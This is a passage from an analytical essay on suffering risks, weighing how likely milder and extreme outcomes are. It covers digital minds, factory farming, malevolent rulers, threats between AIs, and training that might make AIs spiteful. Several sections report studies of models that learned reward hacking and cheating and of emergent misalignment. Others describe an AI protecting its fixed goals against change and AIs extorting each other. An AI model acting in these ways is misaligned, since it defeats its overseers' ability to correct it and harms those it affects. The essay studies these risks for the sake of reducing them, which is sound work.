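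The article gives no number and says that nobody can calculate one precisely. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on the blog Reflective Altruism, objects to this kind of argument. It criticises writers who assign a probability such as 1% to an implausible claim without much new evidence, then rely on the high stakes to make the claim matter. One can nearly always name more claims with high stakes and low probabilities, just as critics of Pascal's wager on God could name many other gods. So a strong claim that initially seems implausible needs extensive argument before it deserves a nontrivial probability.

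The objection is fair, but it has less force against a claim as modest as "not negligible". Putting s-risks below Buffon's cut-off, the highest of the three, requires being more than 99.99% sure that none will ever happen. That much confidence seems hard to justify while basic questions, such as whether digital suffering is possible, remain open. Gregory Lewis points out in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that we routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of one in a million. He limits his claim to probabilities at least that large and allows that a probability of 10^-60 may call for a different approach.

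All this supports taking s-risks seriously as a group. It supports the extreme tier less well. Population growth can increase the number of victims, but an extreme s-risk also requires someone who wants to use vast resources to make them suffer.

An outcome can be likely enough to matter even though any one person is very unlikely to affect it. Kosonen estimates, on conservative assumptions, that donating $10,000 to AI safety would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe within the next 100 years by 1 in 10 billion. That is below Buffon's and Condorcet's cut-offs for ignoring small probabilities, though far above Monton's. According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, she replies that people should consider what they can achieve together. If an asteroid were approaching and each of many defences had only a tiny chance of stopping it, it would be absurd to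 launch none of them. A reader objects in a comment below the summary that a utilitarian should compare the options she has, and she does not control what everyone else does.

### Exceedance probability

The probability of a milder s-risk can mean the probability of an outcome in the milder tier alone, or of any outcome at least that bad. The second is called the exceedance probability. Flood planners use it when they estimate how likely a river is to rise three metres or more, since a town that floods at three metres also floods at five.

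The probability of an outcome that is at least milder can never be lower than the probability of an extreme one:

P(at least milder) = P(milder) + P(severe) + P(extreme)

P(milder) + P(severe) ≥ 0, so P(at least milder) ≥ P(extreme)

The table uses invented numbers to show the difference between the two measures. Each future belongs to the highest tier it reaches.

| Tier (invented numbers) | Probability of this tier alone | Probability of at least this tier |
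|---|---|---|
| No s-risk | 88.9% | 100% |
| Milder | 10% | 11.1% |
| Severe | 1% | 1.1% |
| Extreme | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With these numbers, the probability of some s-risk is about one in nine, which is well above every cut-off and far from being the default. But if an s-risk does happen, a milder one is what to expect, because 10 ÷ 11.1 is about 90%. The probability that it is extreme is then 0.9%, nine times the unconditional figure. (The table leaves out how bad each tier is, so it can't tell us which tier deserves more effort.)

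Exceedance probabilities also help when outcomes are described in too much detail. If someone splits the milder tier into a thousand versions with a probability of 0.01% each, the probability of at least a milder s-risk is still 11.1%. A proposal that Kosonen calls Tail Discounting relies on this. A person using it ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, however finely the outcomes are divided. If the tiers are in order from worst to best, a person with Buffon's cut-off would ignore the worst 0.01%, which is only a tenth of the extreme tier. However, the order depends on moral views. A classical utilitarian might rank a milder s-risk in a mostly happy universe among the best outcomes.

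The two-line proof gives no reason to think that the milder tier alone is more probable than the extreme one. Suppose the probabilities were 1% for milder, 1% for severe and 5% for extreme. The exceedance probabilities would be 7%, 6% and 5%, which is consistent with the proof, yet an extreme s-risk would be five times as probable as a milder one.

A civilisation could care enough about suffering to remove nearly all of it from its farms, economy and simulations, and still be at risk of a sadistic ruler seizing control. S-risks would then rarely arise as by-products of other activities, and most of the remaining danger would come from deliberate cruelty. Showing that milder s-risks are more probable than extreme ones therefore requires evidence that a powerful civilisation is more likely to remain indifferent to suffering than to fall under the control of those who want to cause it.

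## Why milder suffering risks may have a meaningful probability

The case for taking milder s-risks seriously depends on indifference, not cruelty, and it needs four premises:

- The future can contain vastly more minds than have lived so far.
- The most powerful agents in that future may be indifferent to some of those minds.
- Suffering may be a cheap by-product of what these agents want.
- Nobody puts a stop to it afterwards.

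All four premises have to be true, so the probability of an s-risk is the product of their probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier premises are true. With invented values of 60%, 50%, 40% and 50%, the result is 6%. If every premise has a probability of 80%, the result is 41%, and if every premise has a probability of 20%, it is 0.16%. People who disagree moderately about each premise can therefore reach very different estimates of the probability of an s-risk.

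### From ordinary goals to suffering minds

Digital workers, meaning programs that do the computing for a large civilisation, might suffer because of how they learn. Animals evolved to learn from pain, and Baumann takes this as a hint that learning may be more efficient with both negative and positive signals. If a program is complex enough to feel the negative signals, it suffers while it trains. Its owner might gain nothing from finding a painless design. Programs are easy to copy, so a design that works could soon be running in enormous numbers, with any pain it involves repeated in each copy.

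DiGiovanni thinks an s-risk from digital labour is unlikely by default if it is very easy to build digital workers that feel no pain. If it is difficult, some agents will not have a strong enough reason to make the effort.

Detailed simulations could also cause suffering. A civilisation might simulate the evolution of many kinds of life to predict what other civilisations it could meet and avoid harmful encounters. Today's simple models contain nobody who could suffer, but more detail gives better forecasts, and at some level of detail the simulated animals might begin to feel. Sparing them hunger and disease would then make the simulation less accurate, so this suffering is harder to avoid than that of workers, who might do the same job without pain.

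In a review of Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*, Rozas (2023) mentions that experiments on huge numbers of artificial beings could be the cheapest and most reliable way to get accurate results in some sciences. People might also run simulations for fun. Crowds used to watch gladiator fights and public executions, and as Baumann points out, violent video games are harmless only because the characters feel nothing.

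Settlers could also spread wildlife, either by making other planets habitable or by sending out microbes from which animals later evolve. If nobody protected the animals from hunger, predators and disease, each planet would on average have as much suffering as Earth has had over its evolutionary history. The motive may be weak, because machines and digital minds could serve most practical purposes better than animals. But people who value untouched nature for its own sake would not accept machines as a substitute, and DiGiovanni expects them to think spreading life is worth the added suffering.

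Finally, a civilisation might find suffering on other planets and do nothing about it. The Milky Way may have billions of planets that could sustain life. A civilisation able to help the animals there might not care about them, might have other priorities, or might fear making things worse. DiGiovanni expects this fear to fade as forecasting improves, but finds it plausible that other priorities would take precedence. This would require sentient life to be common elsewhere, and nobody has found any sign of that.

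### How far the precedents go

Factory farming is the closest precedent. The people who developed its methods wanted to produce meat, and the animals' suffering was a side effect. According to figures DiGiovanni cites, the meat industry killed about 10 billion land animals in 1970 and 70 billion in 2020, while the human population roughly doubled. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, estimate that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms and think the conditions there probably make their lives not worth living.

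Factory farming is good evidence that a cheap production method can cause mass suffering when people are indifferent to it, and that the suffering can continue for decades after people know about it. It is much weaker evidence about scale. If the number of animals killed each year kept growing at its 1970 to 2020 pace, it would take nearly 180 years to grow a thousandfold, to 70 trillion, and farms would run out of land and feed long before then. Factory farming could become an s-risk only if it spread beyond Earth or if something similar happened to digital minds.

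A forecaster who used factory farming as the only precedent would be too pessimistic. Factory farming comes up in discussions of s-risks because it went so badly, but the same period of technological progress also produced vaccines and anaesthetics, which prevented an enormous amount of suffering.

Slavery fits the same pattern. Slaveholders wanted labour, and DiGiovanni argues that, apart from physical punishment, they mostly did not intend the suffering but permitted it because they gave their victims no moral consideration. Slavery later became illegal almost everywhere, which is evidence that societies can correct themselves, though it took them centuries. Unlike farm animals, enslaved people could describe what was happening to them and could revolt.

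Digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, may speak for themselves and still not be believed. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts on such systems in *Futures with Digital Minds*. Most respondents expected a sizeable number of digital minds to say consistently that they have experiences or deserve legal protection. Respondents also broadly expected the public to underestimate how much these minds can suffer or flourish.

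Wild animal suffering is the largest precedent by number of individuals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that there are about 10,000 times as many vertebrates as humans, and between 100 million and 10 billion times as many insects and spiders. Most small species produce large numbers of young, most of which die young and in pain. Althaus and Gloor's Center on Long-Term Risk article gives evolution as an example of a process that produced vast amounts of suffering without any concern for it. They claim only that this weakly supports their worry, which seems right. Evolution is a better analogy for an AI without compassion than for a human society, whose members can notice suffering.

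Humans have done little to relieve wild animals' suffering, but for most of history they could not have done much. If people gain the means to help and still don't, the precedent will be much stronger.

### Whether populations will grow that large

*Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, a forum discussion of the philosopher David Thorstad's work, summarises an objection to the premise that the future population will be huge. Since the Industrial Revolution, birth rates have fallen as countries got richer, eventually below the level that keeps a population stable, whereas writers on the long-term future tend to assume that populations will grow until they use up the available resources.

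This is a good reason to doubt that there will be trillions of humans, but it applies much less to animals and digital minds. Farmers breed as many chickens as they can sell, and a company can run as many copies of a program as its computers can handle, so a small human population could own an astronomical number of animals or digital workers. The objection is therefore most serious for someone who thinks digital minds cannot suffer, because the remaining mechanisms mostly require animals on very many planets.

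Civilisation would still have to expand beyond Earth, or at least build far more computers than it has now. Brauner and Grosse-Holz write that settling space does "not seem too unlikely" if humanity survives, but give no probability.

### Whether powerful agents will care

The best-known optimistic argument also comes from Brauner and Grosse-Holz. They compare what future agents will want for others with what we would want after long, careful reflection. The two sets of preferences could agree, be opposites or be unrelated. Exact opposites seem very unlikely because an agent could want so many other things. They therefore expect future agents to put far more resources into making minds happy than into making them miserable, which would make the future good on balance under most of the moral views they consider.

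For milder s-risks, the important case is agents whose preferences have nothing to do with ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider this case likely too, especially if humans lose control to an AI with alien goals. They add that the side effects could be devastating if such agents were indifferent to beings we would care about. So their argument makes deliberate cruelty look improbable, but it gives little reason to think indifference is improbable.

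Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the future to be good on balance, but such a future can still contain an s-risk. For example, a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones would contain one.

They reply more directly to the worry about indifference by arguing that people's moral concern has widened over history and may come to include every being that can suffer. They expect factory farming to decline, partly for moral reasons and partly because plant-based or lab-grown meat will probably become cheaper than meat from farmed animals. But they acknowledge that meat consumption per person has been rising for more than fifty years.

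DiGiovanni thinks that if no s-risk occurs, people may well eliminate familiar causes of severe suffering, such as poverty and congenital disease, without any special effort today. He is less confident about beings that people don't usually care about. People may feel no duty to help wild animals because humans didn't cause most of their suffering. Even an AI that shares ordinary human values might cause great suffering to digital minds, and it might create more beings than an AI with alien goals would, because many humans like the idea of spreading life.

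The two sides disagree mainly about how far moral progress depends on convenience. Cheap lab-grown meat would let people stop harming chickens without giving anything up. Helping wild animals would be harder, because someone would have to organise and pay for it, and many conservationists would object. The difficulty of protecting digital minds would depend on how much slower or more expensive painless programs are. Moral concern widened during the twentieth century while factory farming grew, so progress in people's values does not guarantee that total suffering falls.

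Brauner and Grosse-Holz also used a mathematical model to extrapolate today's world into space. The result was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, and negative when they used the square root of that number. With the square root, a being with a ten-thousandth of a human's neurons counts for a hundredth of a human instead of a ten-thousandth, so the suffering of small wild animals outweighs human happiness. Nobody knows which weighting is right, if either is, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that it is unclear whether such a future would be good.

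### Whether anyone would stop it

Later generations will probably know more than we do, and they could decide not to settle space or to stop expanding if it turned out badly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the benefit of leaving them this choice "option value" and find it fairly small. To turn back for moral reasons, future agents would need good values, an accurate picture of the harm and enough coordination to prevent anyone from going ahead alone. Agents like that would probably have settled space fairly humanely anyway. Most of the expected suffering comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not want to stop. In a model where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9 (in arbitrary units), the option to turn back is worth only 0.07.

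AI could make correction even harder. DiGiovanni argues that an AI with a fixed goal would have a strong incentive to protect that goal, because it would use it to judge any proposed change. Distance is another obstacle, because a settlement that changes its mind about animals or digital workers can't easily persuade settlements many light years away to do the same.

On the other hand, milder s-risks are the ones a decent society might correct. Few people defend suffering that is a by-product of ordinary commerce once a painless alternative exists, and a society that already cares about most of its members may eventually notice the rest. The assumption that nobody will intervene is therefore more doubtful for a mostly humane future than for one controlled by an indifferent AI.

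### Whether digital minds will exist

In Caviola and Saad's survey of experts, the median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that someone will eventually create one. The median probability of creation was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. These figures cover only minds whose capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly their lives can go, is at least about as great as a human's, but simpler digital minds might suffer too.

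Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. The differences between groups of respondents fit this warning. The median estimate of the probability that digital minds will be created by 2040 was 50.5% among specialists in digital minds, 50% among experts on AI research and policy, 35% among philosophers and scientists from other fields, and 15% among professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven.

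Less selective surveys also found considerable openness to the idea. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, whose median estimates of the chance that AI will have subjective experience by 2034 were 25–30%. In another survey, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers collected 247 responses through two conferences on consciousness in 2025 and asked which groups contain some conscious members. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), 6% selected current AI systems and 39% selected future ones. Respondents could not answer that they were unsure, so the other 61% do not necessarily think AI will never be conscious.

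These are all opinions, and the science behind them is unsettled. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) argues that science cannot currently determine whether AI can have subjective experience, since experts still disagree about difficult human cases such as unborn children and patients with disorders of consciousness. If so, agreement among experts may show which theories are popular rather than which are true.

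The evidence for consciousness is stronger in animals than in digital minds. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes an early attempt to compare the evidence for consciousness in different systems on a common scale. Under this model, the evidence strongly supports consciousness in chickens. The case for mechanisms that involve animals is therefore stronger than the case for those that involve digital minds, although digital minds could exist in far greater numbers.

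*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) cites a proposal by Sebo and Long to give an AI system moral consideration once the chance that it is conscious reaches 1 in 1,000. That may be a sensible rule for how to treat AI systems, but it isn't evidence that digital suffering is likely.

The number of digital minds matters too. Assuming the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, Caviola and Saad's median respondent expected digital minds to have the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of its creation. That would be fast growth, but a billion is only an eighth of today's human population. An s-risk would require growth to continue far beyond that point, and much of the resulting experience would have to be painful.

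It isn't clear how to count digital minds. *AI and Consciousness* considers the possibility, raised by the philosopher David Chalmers, that every conversation with an AI system creates a separate conscious being that ends with the conversation. One widely used system could then create millions of these beings a day, whereas the same computers would contain very few if each system were only one being.

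### Whether digital minds would suffer

A program could be conscious without being able to suffer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets out the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's view that a conscious system suffers only if it also has a model of itself, has states that feel bad, and experiences those states as real instead of recognising them as part of a model. If engineers could reliably leave out any one of these features, their systems would not suffer.

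In theory, that makes prevention easier, because blocking one condition is enough. But engineers would need to know which features produce suffering and be able to check whether a system has them. A self-model might also help a system plan, so leaving it out could make the system worse at its job.

Designers could make digital minds happy instead of making them unable to suffer. DiGiovanni reports an argument by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, among others, that digital minds could be more productive than biological ones and that people could design them for happiness more efficiently. A civilisation might then have little use for biological minds, and even slight concern for its digital workers could be enough for it to give them good lives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider it fairly likely that creators with some moral concern would make digital minds happy.

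This argument is strongest for minds that someone creates on purpose. Caviola and Saad's respondents were split on whether people will create digital minds deliberately or as by-products of other developments. If consciousness appears by accident in a system built to manage factories, nobody will have designed its feelings. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly argue that the makers of sentient tools optimise them for their tasks rather than for welfare.

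The same experts did not agree on whether digital lives would be good or bad overall, but they leaned slightly towards good. Those who expected good lives mentioned deliberate design and the ability of digital minds to modify themselves. The pessimists mentioned neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training.

An indifferent AI has no reason to prefer painful programs to happy ones, so a mind it creates as a by-product might just as easily enjoy its existence. Animals are probably a poor guide to what digital minds would feel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, and that pressure would not apply to designed minds. Nobody knows whether digital minds would feel more pain or more pleasure by default.

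In the Center on Long-Term Risk article, Althaus and Gloor accept that many of the processes they worry about could also produce happiness, but argue that anyone who gives preventing suffering even somewhat more weight than creating happiness should still expect the harm to outweigh the benefit. They also argue that what people value is complicated, so there are fewer ways to accidentally create something we would value highly than to create severe suffering.

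Both replies are about whether a future shaped by indifference would be good or bad overall, but a future could be good overall and still contain enough suffering to count as an s-risk. If accidental minds were equally likely to be happy or unhappy, about half of an astronomical number of them would still be suffering. Pleasant by-products make an s-risk much less likely only if nearly all by-products are pleasant, or if all the accidental minds in a future share one design and so are all happy or all miserable.

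### The argument from many pathways

Each mechanism may look improbable on its own, but an s-risk needs only one of them. The Center for Reducing Suffering relies on this when it calls s-risks non-negligible. If there are ten independent pathways with a probability of 1% each, the probability that at least one of them leads to an s-risk is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

People tend to underestimate the probability that at least one of several possible events will happen. Althaus and Gloor cite research by Bar-Hillel and Neter in which most participants judged this to be less likely than one particular event in the set, which is impossible. One explanation is that people start from the small probability of a single event and don't adjust upwards enough.

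However, the 9.6% depends on the pathways being independent, and the ones above are not. Digital labour, simulations and violent entertainment with artificial minds all require that digital minds can suffer, so none of these pathways would lead to suffering if digital minds can't.

The table shows the effect of making all ten pathways depend on the same premise while keeping the overall probability of each at 1%. The less probable the premise is, the more probable each pathway must be if the premise is true.

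| Probability of the shared premise | Probability of each pathway if the premise is true | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 2% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 6.5% |
| 2% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.0% |

If several pathways to milder suffering risks share an improbable premise, their combined probability can be little more than that of a single pathway, because the pathways then tend to occur or fail to occur together. A shared premise with a probability of about 50% hardly changes the combined probability.

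A more common mistake is to estimate each pathway's probability while assuming that their shared premise is true. Suppose ten pathways each have a 1% probability if digital minds can suffer. If the chance that digital minds can suffer is 50%, the probability that at least one pathway occurs is half of 9.6%, or 4.8%. If that chance is 20%, the probability is 1.9%.

In a more realistic mixture, six pathways might involve digital minds and four might involve animals. Suppose again that each has a probability of 1% if its victims can suffer, that digital minds have a 50% chance of being able to suffer, and that animals certainly can. The probability of at least one s-risk is then about 6.8%. If digital minds could not suffer, the four animal pathways would still give a probability of 3.9%. All ten pathways also require a civilisation large enough to cause suffering on that scale, and if the chance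 of that is 50%, the 6.8% falls to 3.4%.

The figures of ten pathways and 1% each are only illustrations. Someone could divide the pathways more finely, for example by splitting digital labour into mining, transport and research, and arrive at a hundred, but each would then have a smaller probability. With a hundred independent pathways at 0.1% each, the probability that at least one occurs is 9.5%, almost the same as with ten at 1%.

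Most of these pathways also assume that the agents involved are indifferent to the suffering they cause. Agents who cared about every being that can suffer would look for painless workers, avoid cruel experiments, and hesitate to seed planets with animals, which are precautions that indifferent agents might not take. The chance of a milder s-risk therefore depends more on whether the agents who control the most resources care about the minds their projects affect than on how many pathways one can list.

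## Why extreme suffering risks are thought unlikely, and what could bring them about

Indifference to suffering makes milder s-risks plausible, but it is also the main reason to think extreme ones are unlikely, because an indifferent agent has no reason to use a star's energy to produce suffering.

### The argument from indifferent goals

DiGiovanni argues that most goals an agent could have, such as proving theorems, making paperclips or settling as many planets as possible, include neither causing nor preventing suffering. If developers fail to give an AI the values they intended, it will therefore probably be indifferent to suffering rather than want to cause it.

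To get from there to the conclusion that extreme s-risks are unlikely, one needs four premises:

- Most possible goals are indifferent to suffering.
- Whatever shapes the goals of powerful agents does not favour a wish to cause suffering.
- Indifferent agents rarely find it useful to cause intense suffering on purpose.
- Agents who do want to cause it rarely gain enough power, or keep it long enough, to do so on a cosmic scale.

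The claim about possible goals is mostly conceptual, though "most" is vague without an agreed way of counting goals. The other three premises are empirical. Evolution, politics and AI training favour some goals over others, so a goal that is rare among all possible goals can be common among those that rulers or AIs actually have. For example, the wish to see wrongdoers suffer is found in nearly every human society.

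DiGiovanni also mentions the lack of direct evidence for s-risks as a reason to think them very improbable. This is a weak reason in the case of extreme s-risks, because nobody has yet had the resources, such as those of a star, to cause suffering on that scale.

An extreme s-risk needs an agent with both a reason to produce suffering and lasting power, and agents with such a reason may be more likely than others to gain power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a thousand is a committed sadist. If sadists were ten times as likely as others to become rulers, about 1% of rulers would be sadists, compared with 0.1% if they were equally likely.

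### Cruel rulers

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that cruel people often rise to power. It calls people malevolent if they score very high on at least some of the four traits that psychologists group as the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own gain), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. These traits tend to occur together. Since Machiavellian and narcissistic people are often obsessed with power or fame, malevolent people may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders.

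The main precedents are Stalin, Mao and Hitler. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, he loved the film and had it shown repeatedly.

Althaus and Baumann caution that this evidence is limited. The personality of someone long dead is hard to judge, and historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Political instability or extremist ideology may also explain the atrocities better than personality does. But they also note that leaders of autocratic systems who had more benevolent traits, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, pursued relatively good policies, which suggests that personality matters at least where one person holds most of the power.

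These cases are good evidence that a cruel person can come to rule a large country, but weaker evidence that such a person would want unlimited suffering. Much of the suffering under these three rulers came from war, famine and terror that served other aims. Even the Holocaust was an attempt to exterminate people, not to keep them alive in pain. For an extreme s-risk, a ruler would have to create victims and sustain their suffering, which goes beyond anything these three did.

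### Retribution

Many people who would never hurt an innocent person believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even when the punishment deters nobody. This makes retribution a more common motive than sadism. DiGiovanni points out that retribution appears throughout history, so it may well persist into the long-term future unless people argue against it. Hostility to outgroups can strengthen the desire for retribution, and a dictator might use savage punishments to display power.

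Religious ideas of hell are the most striking precedent. According to an essay on Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering, many Christians and Muslims have regarded the eternal torture of most of humanity as part of divine justice. So a moral view with no upper limit on punishment can win a very large following. But believing that God will punish sinners forever is very different from being willing to do it oneself, and most believers have never had the means to try.

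Retribution is also limited by the number of people there are to punish. If a regime tormented all eight billion people alive today for a billion years, the total would be 8 × 10^18 years of suffering. If a star supported 10^25 minds, their suffering could exceed that total a million times over in a single year. To reach the extreme tier, a vengeful ruler would have to punish a far larger future population, or keep making copies of the guilty to punish them again. A ruler who wanted to punish only those who deserved it might object that a new copy has done nothing wrong.

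### Threats between powerful AIs

An agent that is indifferent to suffering may cause suffering in order to pressure someone who cares about it. In *How can we reduce s-risks?*, Baumann (2021) considers extortion and escalating conflict one of the most plausible ways for worst-case outcomes to arise.

For a threat to cause extreme suffering, several conditions must hold. At least two agents must be powerful enough that neither can overrule the other. One of them must care about suffering, since a threat to torment simulated minds would not sway an AI that wants only paperclips. The other must threaten to cause suffering unless it gets what it wants. The threat must then fail, and the agent that made it must carry it out on an enormous scale.

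Carrying out a threat that has already failed seems pointless, because it uses up resources and gains nothing. But an agent might commit itself in advance to following through, so that others take it seriously. Let G be what it gains if the target gives in, C the cost of carrying out the threat, and p the probability that the target gives in. The threat has a positive expected value if

p × G − (1 − p) × C > 0, or in other words p > C ÷ (G + C).

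If G is 100 and C is 5, the threat is worth making whenever p is above about 4.8%, so an agent could rationally make threats that it expects to fail 19 times out of 20. The target's best defence is a reputation for never giving in, which reduces p to zero and means the agent should expect to lose by making the threat. The danger is greatest when both sides commit before learning what the other has done.

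Human history has plenty of wars, hostage-taking and extortion. DiGiovanni argues that the known causes of conflict between rational people would apply to AIs too, to the extent that the AIs behave as game theory predicts. However, all sides would be better off with a settlement that avoided the damage, and very capable AIs might be good at finding one. Baumann notes that today's societies limit extortion fairly successfully by outlawing it, but he doubts such laws would hold in a conflict over space or between advanced AIs.

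One proposed safeguard is to give an AI a surrogate goal, an extra aim that nobody originally cared about, such as preventing the existence of some harmless object. The hope is that others would threaten this goal instead of the AI's original ones. If a threat failed and was carried out, the threatener would then create a harmless object rather than torment a population. The Center on Long-Term Risk is working on a related idea, "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how AIs bargain that should leave every party at least as well off. In its 2025 review, it reported drafting proposals for AI companies. It is unclear whether an AI's opponents would believe in its surrogate goal, or whether companies would adopt such proposals.

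### Training that selects for spite

The way developers train an AI might also lead it to value harm for its own sake. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as "a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions". A terminal preference is one that an agent holds for its own sake.

The Center on Long-Term Risk report describes several ways in which training might make an AI spiteful. The simplest is competition. Suppose training keeps only the highest scorer in a group, and an AI with 10 points faces a rival with 12. Taking 3 points from the rival wins just as surely as earning 3 more, so training may reward the wish to harm rivals. Spite can also benefit an AI because others give in more easily to an agent that seems willing to suffer heavy losses in a fight. An AI that learns by imitating people may copy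 their habit of retaliating even when they gain nothing by it. Finally, an AI may apply a lesson too broadly, as people seem to do when they take revenge far out of proportion to the offence.

A tendency to punish harshly is especially hard to train away. A group of AIs might all cooperate because each would punish any betrayal without limit. If no betrayal occurs during training, neither does the punishment, so nothing corrects its severity. The first betrayal after training might then set off a punishment that no developer had seen.

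According to the report, vengefulness is ubiquitous among humans and hostility to outgroups is widespread, but a general wish to seriously harm everyone is rare. If training resembled evolution, we would expect AIs with particular enemies to be more common than AIs that hate everybody.

It is also uncertain whether spiteful habits would last. An AI might learn to want to hurt rivals only where doing so raises its score. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton say that motives formed early in training may harden into an AI's final goals, or that its goals may depend only on the training objective and the kinds of solutions neural networks tend to find. They don't know which is true, and they are not confident that anyone can reduce spite in an AI whose other values have gone wrong. But they suggest measures that would take fairly little effort, such as judging AIs by their own performance rather than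 their rank, or removing vindictive examples from the training data.

Experiments on language models give this concern some support. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated tasks. It regards malicious personas as an alignment failure that is especially worrying for s-risks. One of its researchers co-wrote the main paper on emergent misalignment. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the effect appeared in several models, including GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, but that it remains unclear how the bad behaviour spreads between tasks.

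Even fairly innocent training examples can have this effect. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in how a task measures success. The tasks were harmless, but in some cases the models became more broadly misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov found a more limited effect in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They let two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, learn by trial and error in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Both models learned to cheat, including in new environments, but neither became egregiously misaligned.

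None of this shows that training produces spite. A model can give malicious answers without having a stable wish to make anyone suffer, and simple changes to training can prevent some of the effect. The most relevant experiment would test whether models trained on games in which one player's gain is another's loss become spiteful in other settings. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported in 2025 that it had investigated this question but had not yet published the results.

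### Near misses and the sign error of 2019

A near miss is an attempt to give an AI good values that almost succeeds and, as a result, turns out worse than if it had failed completely. Teaching an AI to recognise and prevent suffering also gives it the concept it would need to cause suffering deliberately, which an AI that had never learned what suffering is could not do.

The essay on Reducing Suffering describes two versions. In "SignFlip", an AI contains a perfect description of human values, V, and is told to maximize V. An error turns V into −V, so the AI tries to create the worst future it can. In "MisconfiguredMinds", people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and its creatures suffer from something like severe depression or anxiety. Their suffering would be far less intense than under SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying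 to cause it. MisconfiguredMinds would be a severe s-risk, while SignFlip is a clear case of an extreme one.

A small sign error of this kind has already happened. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training a language model at OpenAI to continue texts in ways that people liked. The model received a score based on human ratings, minus a penalty for drifting too far from natural language. In simplified form, it was meant to maximise

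score − β × drift,

where β sets the size of the penalty. While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of this reward. On its own, that would have rewarded drift as well as low ratings, and the model would probably have produced gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so that the two errors cancelled out for drift and the model maximised

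−score − β × drift.

Training therefore pushed the model towards fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The researchers had instructed raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when given an innocent prompt. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that a device like Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any rater halt a training run, could have prevented it.

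The incident is evidence that careful people make sign errors, which can produce the reverse of what they wanted. It was harmless, and the error was obvious as soon as someone looked at the output. To cause an s-risk, a similar error would have to go undetected in testing in a far more important system, or occur after testing, and the AI would have to be powerful enough to stop anyone from correcting it. Independent teams could specify the AI's values separately and compare the results, and error-correcting memory could guard against random hardware faults. A subtler mistake about what happiness consists of would be harder to detect but less likely to produce the worst possible torment.

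### The plain, the peak and the pit

LessWrong users have pictured all possible superintelligent AIs as a landscape in which height represents how good the resulting future is. In this picture, most of the landscape is a flat plain of AIs that have no interest in humans, kill everyone and pursue some goal like making paperclips. AIs with good values form a tall, thin peak. Around the peak is a ring-shaped pit, much deeper than the peak is high, containing AIs that closely resemble the good ones but have a crucial flaw.

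If this picture is right, the great size of the plain is little comfort to people who are aiming for the peak. They should compare their chances of reaching the peak with their chances of landing in the pit. Let the plain have a value of 0, the peak a value of 1 and the pit a value of −D. Aiming for the peak is better than settling for the plain if

P(peak) > D × P(pit).

If someone thinks the pit is as bad as the peak is good, D is 1 and the peak only has to be more likely than the pit. If D is 1,000, the peak has to be a thousand times as likely. D depends partly on how much suffering the pit contains and partly on how the person weighs suffering against happiness.

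But the picture assumes that almost-good AIs usually produce terrible futures, which is the point in dispute. Some small mistakes would only make a good future slightly less good. An AI might undervalue music or be too cautious about letting people take risks. SignFlip is only one symbol away from success, but most one-symbol errors in a program stop it from working or make little difference. Most almost-good AIs may therefore produce fairly good futures, with a few terrible exceptions. Indifferent AIs could also cause suffering as a by-product, so the futures they produce may not all be neutral.

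### Whether partial success at alignment raises the risk

Near misses would hardly ever happen if nobody tried to align AI with human values, and they wouldn't happen at all if alignment worked perfectly. The essay on Reducing Suffering concludes that the risk must peak somewhere in between, so more alignment research could raise or lower it, depending on which side of the peak we are on.

The kind of research also matters. If a is the probability that an AI's goals are about human values at all, and b is the probability that such an AI gets those values right, then the probability of a near miss is a × (1 − b).

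| AI's goals are about human values (a, invented) | It gets them right if so (b, invented) | Probability of a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% |
| 50% | 99% | 0.5% |

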